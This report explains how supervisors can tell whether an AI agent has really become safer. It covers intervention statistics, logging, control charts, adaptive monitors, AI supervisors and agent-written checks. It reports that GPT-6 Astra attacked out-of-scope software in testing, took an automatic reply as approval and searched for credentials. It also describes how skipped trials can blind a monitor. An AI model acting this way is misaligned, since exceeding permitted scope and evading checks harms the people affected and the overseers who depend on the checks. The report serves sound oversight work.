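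People also seem to be less involved in harder tasks. Across agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. A user who moves on to more complex work may therefore face more failures but see a smaller share of them.

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Together, these changes are better evidence of improvement than a fall in interventions alone, because they include a measure of results. But Claude judged both how hard each task was and whether it had succeeded, and the success rate may not count failures that surfaced after the session.

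None of these figures can show whether the agent had earned its users' trust. Claude Code asked for approval by default during the period studied, so some people may have changed the setting because they disliked the requests. People with worse experiences may also have stopped using the product before reaching 750 sessions. The population also keeps changing. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

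To find out whether the agent earned its users' trust, a researcher would need to know how often it failed on comparable work, including failures its users missed. Suppose two people both let the agent act without approval after 750 sessions, one after testing its work for months and the other because they were tired of clicking "approve". They would look the same in Anthropic's approval figures.

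## Which records, displays and alarms help?

A company that oversees its own agent can avoid some of this uncertainty by deciding in advance what to record. Most of the methods in this section are supported only by statistics. Researchers have tested a few on people, but apparently never on someone supervising a slowly learning agent.

### What to write down

| In the record | Error it prevents | Evidence |
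|---|---|---|
| Number of changes beside every failure count | Mistaking more work for more risk | Arithmetic |
| One written definition of a failure and of a risky action, for both periods | Counting milder cases once the worst become rare | Experiments show the shift in people, but an instruction to be consistent did not cure it |
| Skipped checks and near misses, separate from failures | Judging the agent by its luck | Experiments show outcome bias in people, but did not test logs |
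| A mark on recent periods that are still incomplete | Seeing an improvement at the end of every month | Arithmetic |
| A constant share of random audits | Mistaking fewer reviews for fewer failures | Arithmetic |
| The same tests for every version | Mistaking an easier month for learning | Statistics, and experiments in which people compared game-playing agents |

A written definition may not be enough, since people's standards can shift without their noticing. The company could shuffle old and new log entries together, remove the dates and give them all to one reviewer. Any drift in the reviewer's standard would then affect both versions of the agent about equally. This should work if standards shift because the mix of cases changes, but it needs testing with real logs.

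The log must record whether the agent ran its safety check, whatever the outcome, so that reviewers can tell near misses from safe successes. An entry such as "no trial run, change worked" is enough. A reviewer can also judge the agent's choice with the outcome hidden, which prevents outcome bias.

If half of a month's failures usually surface after it ends, May's entry in early June might read "8 failures so far, about 16 expected". The company should add the late failures to May, when the agent caused them, not to June.

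Random audits also let the company measure how many faulty changes its reviewers catch. Suppose it plants 50 faulty changes in a copy of the data, mixes them with the audited changes, and finds that reviewers catch 40. Their detection rate is about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 67% to 89%. If they catch only 20 of 50 in the summer, recorded failures may fall because reviewers are missing more of them.

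### Repeating the same tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a comparison of OpenAI models on 28 September 2026. AISI ran a simulated security exercise many times and counted how often each model attacked software outside the permitted scope. The older GPT-5.6 Sol completed such an attack in 6.3% of runs and the newer GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

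If both models had the same number of runs, the percentages imply at least 48 each. With 48 runs each, Sol would have made three attacks and Astra 14. Two equally risky models would show a gap that large in fewer than one in a hundred comparisons. But the models may have noticed that the environment was simulated, and the institute had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. Astra often asked for permission and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval.

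A different test of the same two models had the opposite result. OpenAI's system card, its published account of Astra's testing, describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, gives the counts as 34 and 73 and adds that Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

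Both results can be right, because a model may become safer in ordinary coding and more dangerous in a security exercise. A supervisor therefore needs tests that resemble the agent's own work. The results also come from separately released models, whereas a supervisor would compare successive versions of one agent.

Tests based on past failures can show that an old weakness has returned, but they also can't reveal new kinds of weakness. For example, OpenAI checks that Astra resists jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The institute calls finding new kinds of failure an urgent and open technical question, Help Net Security reports.

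A fixed test can also become too easy. The institute built a simulated company network and asked models to break into it. Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The success rate doesn't distinguish the two newer models, although the median run time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4. This exercise measured ability, not risk-taking, but a test of skipped checks would also stop distinguishing versions once they all passed it. The company also has to keep some tests out of the agent's training, or the agent may learn the tests without changing its habits elsewhere.

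### Control charts

Walter Shewhart developed control charts in the 1920s to help manufacturers avoid reacting to chance variation. A control chart plots each result over time, with a centre line at the average and limits usually set three standard deviations above and below it. A point outside the limits is a signal to look for a cause.

If failures are independent, the standard deviation of a weekly count is the square root of its average. The old database agent averages four failures a week, so its standard deviation is two, and limits set three standard deviations either side of the average are −2 and 10. The weekly count would exceed ten by chance about once every seven years. If the average doubled to eight, the chart would take about five weeks on average to signal.

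The same chart can never signal an improvement, because its lower limit is −2 failures a week and even a long series of weeks without failures would stay above that. Counting in four-week periods moves the limits to 4 and 28, so three failures or fewer would signal an improvement. But an agent that now averages eight failures per period would take almost two years, on average, to produce a count that low.

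Users of control charts often add a rule that treats a run of points on one side of the centre line, such as eight in a row, as a sign of change. The improved agent would take about 17 weeks on average to have eight consecutive weeks with fewer than four failures. The old agent would have such a run by chance about once in 27 years.

A chart of skipped checks works much better. The old agent skips an average of 20 checks a week, which puts the chart's limits at about 7 and 33. Once the average drops to ten, the count has a 21% chance each week of falling below the lower limit, so the chart signals after about five weeks on average.

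### The time between rare failures

A weekly failure chart is of little use for an agent that makes 200 changes a week and fails on 0.2% of them, because two-thirds of the weeks have no failures. The supervisor can instead plot the number of changes between failures, which averages 500, or two and a half weeks' work. Counting changes instead of days also adjusts for differences in how many changes the agent makes from day to day.

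Gaps vary enormously by chance. If failures are independent, one gap in 20 is more than three times as long as the average. The table compares that limit with a much stricter one:

| Signal when a gap exceeds | Average time to a false signal | Average time to a signal after the rate halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 changes | 48 weeks | 17 weeks |
| 3,300 changes | 36 years | 2.5 years |

The supervisor doesn't have to wait for the next failure, since the current gap between failures can pass the limit while it is still open. But an open gap is also the least reliable part of the chart, because it is shorter than it looks if a failure from, say, three weeks ago has not yet been discovered.

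### A running total

Each point on a control chart is judged mostly by itself, so several fairly good weeks may add up to nothing. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence instead, in what statisticians call a cumulative-sum chart. To look for a fall from four failures a week to two, the supervisor updates a total after every week:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + 2.89 − this week's failures)

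The total signals an improvement when it rises above a limit chosen in advance.

The 2.89 comes from (4 − 2)/ln(4/2). A week with x failures is 2^(2.89 − x) times as likely under an average of two as under an average of four, so each point in the total doubles the odds in favour of the improved agent. A week with one failure adds 1.89 points, and a week with five subtracts 2.11. Because the total never drops below zero, a bad spring doesn't have to be offset before an improvement in the summer can show.

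Suppose the agent improves after the fourth of ten weeks, and the limit is 5:

| Week | Failures | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −2.11 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | +0.89 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 4 | −1.11 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | −2.11 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | +0.89 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 1 | +1.89 | 2.78 |
| 7 | 3 | −0.11 | 2.67 |
| 8 | 1 | +1.89 | 4.56 |
| 9 | 2 | +0.89 | 5.45 |
| 10 | 3 | −0.11 | 5.34 |

The total passes 5 in week 9, the improved agent's fifth week. No single week proved anything, and week 2 was as good as weeks 5 and 9. A lower limit would have given a faster signal but also more false ones:

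| Limit | Average time to a false signal | Average delay after the improvement | Signal in this series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42 weeks | 4 weeks | Week 8 |
| 5 | 3 years | 6 weeks | Week 9 |
| 7 | More than 10 years | 8 weeks | None |

The delays assume that the total is at zero when the agent improves. The right limit depends on what the supervisor will do after a signal. One false signal a year is acceptable if the supervisor will only read 50 log entries in response, but a higher limit is better if the supervisor will stop requiring approval for billing changes.

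A six-week delay looks much better than the earlier comparison of two periods, which required nearly twelve weeks in each. But much of the difference arises because the running total treats the old average of four as known. If the true average was three, the total will too readily signal a fall to two.

The method also requires complete failure counts. If half of the old agent's failures are discovered late, its known failures average two a week, and the total climbs as it would for an improved agent. The supervisor should leave out the most recent weeks or recalculate the total whenever late failures arrive. When the workload varies, the supervisor should replace 2.89 with 0.0144 times the number of changes that week. Scaling by the number of changes does not correct for a month in which the work is harder.

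A gradual improvement takes longer to show. If the average falls steadily from four to two over 23 weeks, the total does not tend to rise until the average drops below 2.89, about 13 weeks in. The supervisor can again save time by counting skipped checks. For a fall from 20 a week to ten, the number to add is 14.4, and a total with a limit of 5 will signal within two weeks about four times in five.

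After accepting that the agent has improved, the supervisor can reverse the calculation to look for a relapse. Each week, the supervisor adds the number of failures minus 2.89 to a running total. A rising total suggests a return to four failures a week.

### How people read the charts

A chart helps only if its reader draws the right conclusion. Schmidtke, Watson and Vlaev tested this in 2017 with members of the public and hospital staff. One experiment compared hospitals, and another showed results over time with or without control lines. People identified unusual results more accurately with control charts, but they had limited success applying this to harder questions, such as which hospital to choose for treatment.

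Supervisors may have similar trouble. A point below the lower limit means something has probably changed, but the chart can't show whether the agent learned, the work became easier or the reviewers looked less closely. It also can't show how much freedom the agent should have.

Many organisations use red, amber and green instead of limits. Anhøj and Hellesøe argued in 2017 that such reports distract people with random variation, because the colour shows only whether a result met its target. They didn't run an experiment, but the database agent illustrates the problem. If two or fewer failures a week is green, three is amber, and four or more is red, the old agent would be green in 24% of weeks, amber in 20% and red in 57%. Its colour would change from one week to the next 58% of the time, although the agent never changed.

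However, simplifying a record can make a real trend easier to see. Liu and colleagues (2025) showed 799 people either continuous climate data, such as temperatures, or yes-or-no data, such as whether a lake had frozen each winter. Those who saw the yes-or-no data judged the impact of climate change to be 0.4 standard deviations greater. Further experiments and modelling suggested that yes-or-no data create an illusion of sudden shifts.

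The yes-or-no version gave people a stronger impression of change, even though the underlying trends were equivalent. The choice of cut-off would also matter in a supervisor's report. If a "bad week" is one with four or more failures, 57% of the old agent's weeks are bad, compared with 14% of the improved agent's. Bad weeks are then about a quarter as common, although failures have only halved. A reader who sees only the bad weeks may conclude that the agent suddenly became safe. Showing the weekly counts beside the yes-or-no marks would let the reader check that impression.

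### Showing how the advice was reached

A display can also help a supervisor judge individual actions. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. An automated aid recommended one of the vehicles based on their speed, fuel consumption and ease of detection. The aid was 65% reliable for some people and 90% for others.

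All participants saw the aid's scores for both vehicles. Half also saw how the aid had reached those scores, including which hazards it took into account and how much each one changed the score. Participants chose a vehicle and said whether the aid's information was accurate, and they learned the right answers after every mission.

When the recommended vehicle was the right one, people with the extra detail got both answers right 94% of the time, compared with 88% for people without it. They reached correct decisions in 13.5 seconds instead of 18. People without the detail used good advice less accurately when it came from the 65% aid than from the 90% aid, but that difference was not statistically reliable among people who had the detail.

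The extra detail did not help people catch the more reliable aid's mistakes. They rejected 65% of its wrong recommendations with the detail and 67% without it. People who saw the detail with the less reliable aid rejected 76% of its wrong recommendations. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people checked the explanations less carefully when the aid was usually right. The evidence for this is thin, because nobody using the 90% aid saw more than 12 errors and the study didn't record where people looked.

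An approval screen for the database agent could similarly list which checks the agent ran and what they found. This might stop a supervisor from refusing sound changes by an agent with a poor reputation. It might be less help in catching a good agent's rare bad changes, which are the kind that remain after an agent improves. Each aid's reliability stayed the same throughout the experiment, so the results can't show how one person's reading habits would change over time. The detail also made no difference to how much people trusted the aid.

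### Monitors that learn from outcomes

No one can read every action a busy agent takes, so companies also use automatic monitors. These monitors can become less reliable as the agent learns, because the patterns that once preceded its failures may no longer do so.

In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for robots whose policies turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. During each attempt at a task, the monitor calculates a risk score from the policy's internal activity and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. After each attempt, it adjusts how it calculates the score based on whether the robot succeeded.

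The threshold changes only after successful attempts, because only those can produce a false alarm. In simulation, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. These adjustments balance when one success in ten sets off an alarm, which was the target. The false alarm rate stayed close to 10%, but rose to between 19% and 37% when two conditions changed at once, such as when the light was dimmer and the objects were recoloured.

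In the later part of each simulated change, the monitor that kept learning missed between 4% and 20% of failures, compared with 10% to 61% for the same monitor without further learning. These figures overstate how well the monitors work because they count an alarm at any time before the attempt ended. Failed attempts in the simulation always ran to the time limit, so an alarm that went off whenever an attempt took too long would also catch them. On the main set of tasks, the learning monitor flagged only 48% of failures within the time taken by the quickest successful attempt, and the fixed monitor flagged 39%.

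Jadhav and colleagues also replayed 434 recorded runs of real robots that switched to a new task or policy without warning. They measured how often each monitor scored a failed run higher than a successful run of the same task, where 50% is chance. The learning monitor did so 66% of the time and the fixed one 54%, but the learning monitor was no better in the first ten runs after the switch. It was worse before the switch, at 56% against 62%, because there was nothing new to learn and the updates added noise.

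Late and missing outcomes reduced the benefit. In the real runs, it fell by six percentage points when half of the outcomes were lost, and by two when they arrived five runs late. The robots also failed far more often than the database agent, with simulated failure rates from 12% to 81% depending on the conditions. At a 40% failure rate, sixty attempts provide 24 failures to learn from. The old database agent would take six weeks to produce that many, and the improved one would take twelve.

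### AI supervisors

One AI model can also check another's actions before they take effect. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested this in a simulated online shop, where agents issued refunds, cancelled orders and corrected stock records. A supervising model saw each irreversible action in advance and could replace one per run, without knowing whether the run would fail.

Five supervising models each saw 62 runs that had failed and 25 that had succeeded. Each stepped in on 59 to 62 of the failed runs and one to eight of the successful ones. To measure the effect, Canale and Soulis restored the shop to its earlier state, replaced the agent's action with the supervisor's and let the original agent continue. They compared the results with continuations from the agent's own action. Stepping in raised the success rate on the failed runs by 31 to 46 percentage points, but many still failed.

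A model that explains failures well may not be good at preventing them. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45 points when it was given the whole run and told it had failed, but by only 31 points when it intervened during the run. It tended to intervene early and make the agent read another document, after which the agent could repeat its mistake. The other three models tested in both roles showed no clear gap.

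These runs were probably easier to judge than ordinary ones. Canale and Soulis kept a failure only if the agent rarely avoided it on a second try, and a success only if the agent usually repeated it. More than two-thirds of the runs were failures, so a supervisor that was quick to step in would usually be right.

### Checks the agent writes for itself

Agents can also write their own monitors. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had agents write programs for five kinds of task, including arcade games and the management of a simulated computer service. The agents improved their programs over several rounds and, in some versions, also wrote checks to run alongside them. The researchers then changed the environment and counted a program as failing if it lost more than half its performance.

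OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote checks that missed 52% to 89% of failures in four of the five tasks and caught all eight failures in the fifth. The estimates are uncertain, partly because a few of the changes caused most of the failures in one game. In three of the first four tasks, the program had access to its own results. In those three, a simple rule that raised an alarm when the program's number of successes halved missed only 7% to 9% of failures.

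In one game, a submarine has to rescue divers. The program checked that reaching a diver added one to the number on board. When the researchers made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one, so the check never ran and rescues fell to zero without an alarm. The database agent's record could have the same flaw. If an alarm sounds only when a trial on a copy of the data goes wrong, an agent that stops running trials will never set it off.

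The remedy is to record how often each check runs, which is its exposure. In the submarine game, an alarm based on unusual numbers of contradictions missed 61% of failures. When it also counted how often each check confirmed that things were normal, it missed 15% and gave false alarms in 4% of unchanged episodes.

After the researchers told Codex that it would be called back to repair the program only if a check broke, its miss rate fell from 69% to 6% in the submarine game and from 95% to zero in a report-compiling task. Three open-weight models received the same explanation and still missed 84% to 100%.

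| Monitor | Failures missed | Needless alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps learning from outcomes, in simulation (Jadhav and colleagues) | 4–20% | About 10% of successes, 19–37% when two changes coincided |
| AI supervisors (Canale and Soulis) | 0–5% | 4–32% of good runs |
| Codex's own checks (Cao and colleagues) | 0–89% | 0–32% of programs that still worked after a change |
| Codex's own checks, once it knew their purpose | 0–6% | 9–12% of programs that still worked after a change |

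The studies define failures differently, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. In particular, a failing run was counted as "missed" by the AI supervisors only if they never stepped in, even though stepping in often didn't save the run.

### Fewer failures, almost as many alarms

The number of alarms can be a poor measure of an agent's risk-taking, because many alarms may be false. Suppose a monitor catches every failure of the database agent and wrongly flags 12% of sound changes, the false-alarm rate of two of the five AI supervisors. The old agent sets off about 27.5 alarms a week, four of them for real failures. The improved agent sets off about 25.8, two of them for real failures, so alarms fall by only 6% even though failures halve.

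The alarms have also become less useful, because only one in 13 is now real, down from one in seven before the improvement. A supervisor who investigates them all will find that more and more are false, and may stop investigating just as the remaining failures become harder to find by other means.

A monitor that adjusts its own threshold makes the alarm count even less informative. If it is set to flag 10% of successful actions, it will keep flagging about 10% of them no matter how careful the agent becomes. To compare two versions of the agent, the company should run one fixed version of the monitor on both sets of logs and have a person check a random sample of the alarms from each.
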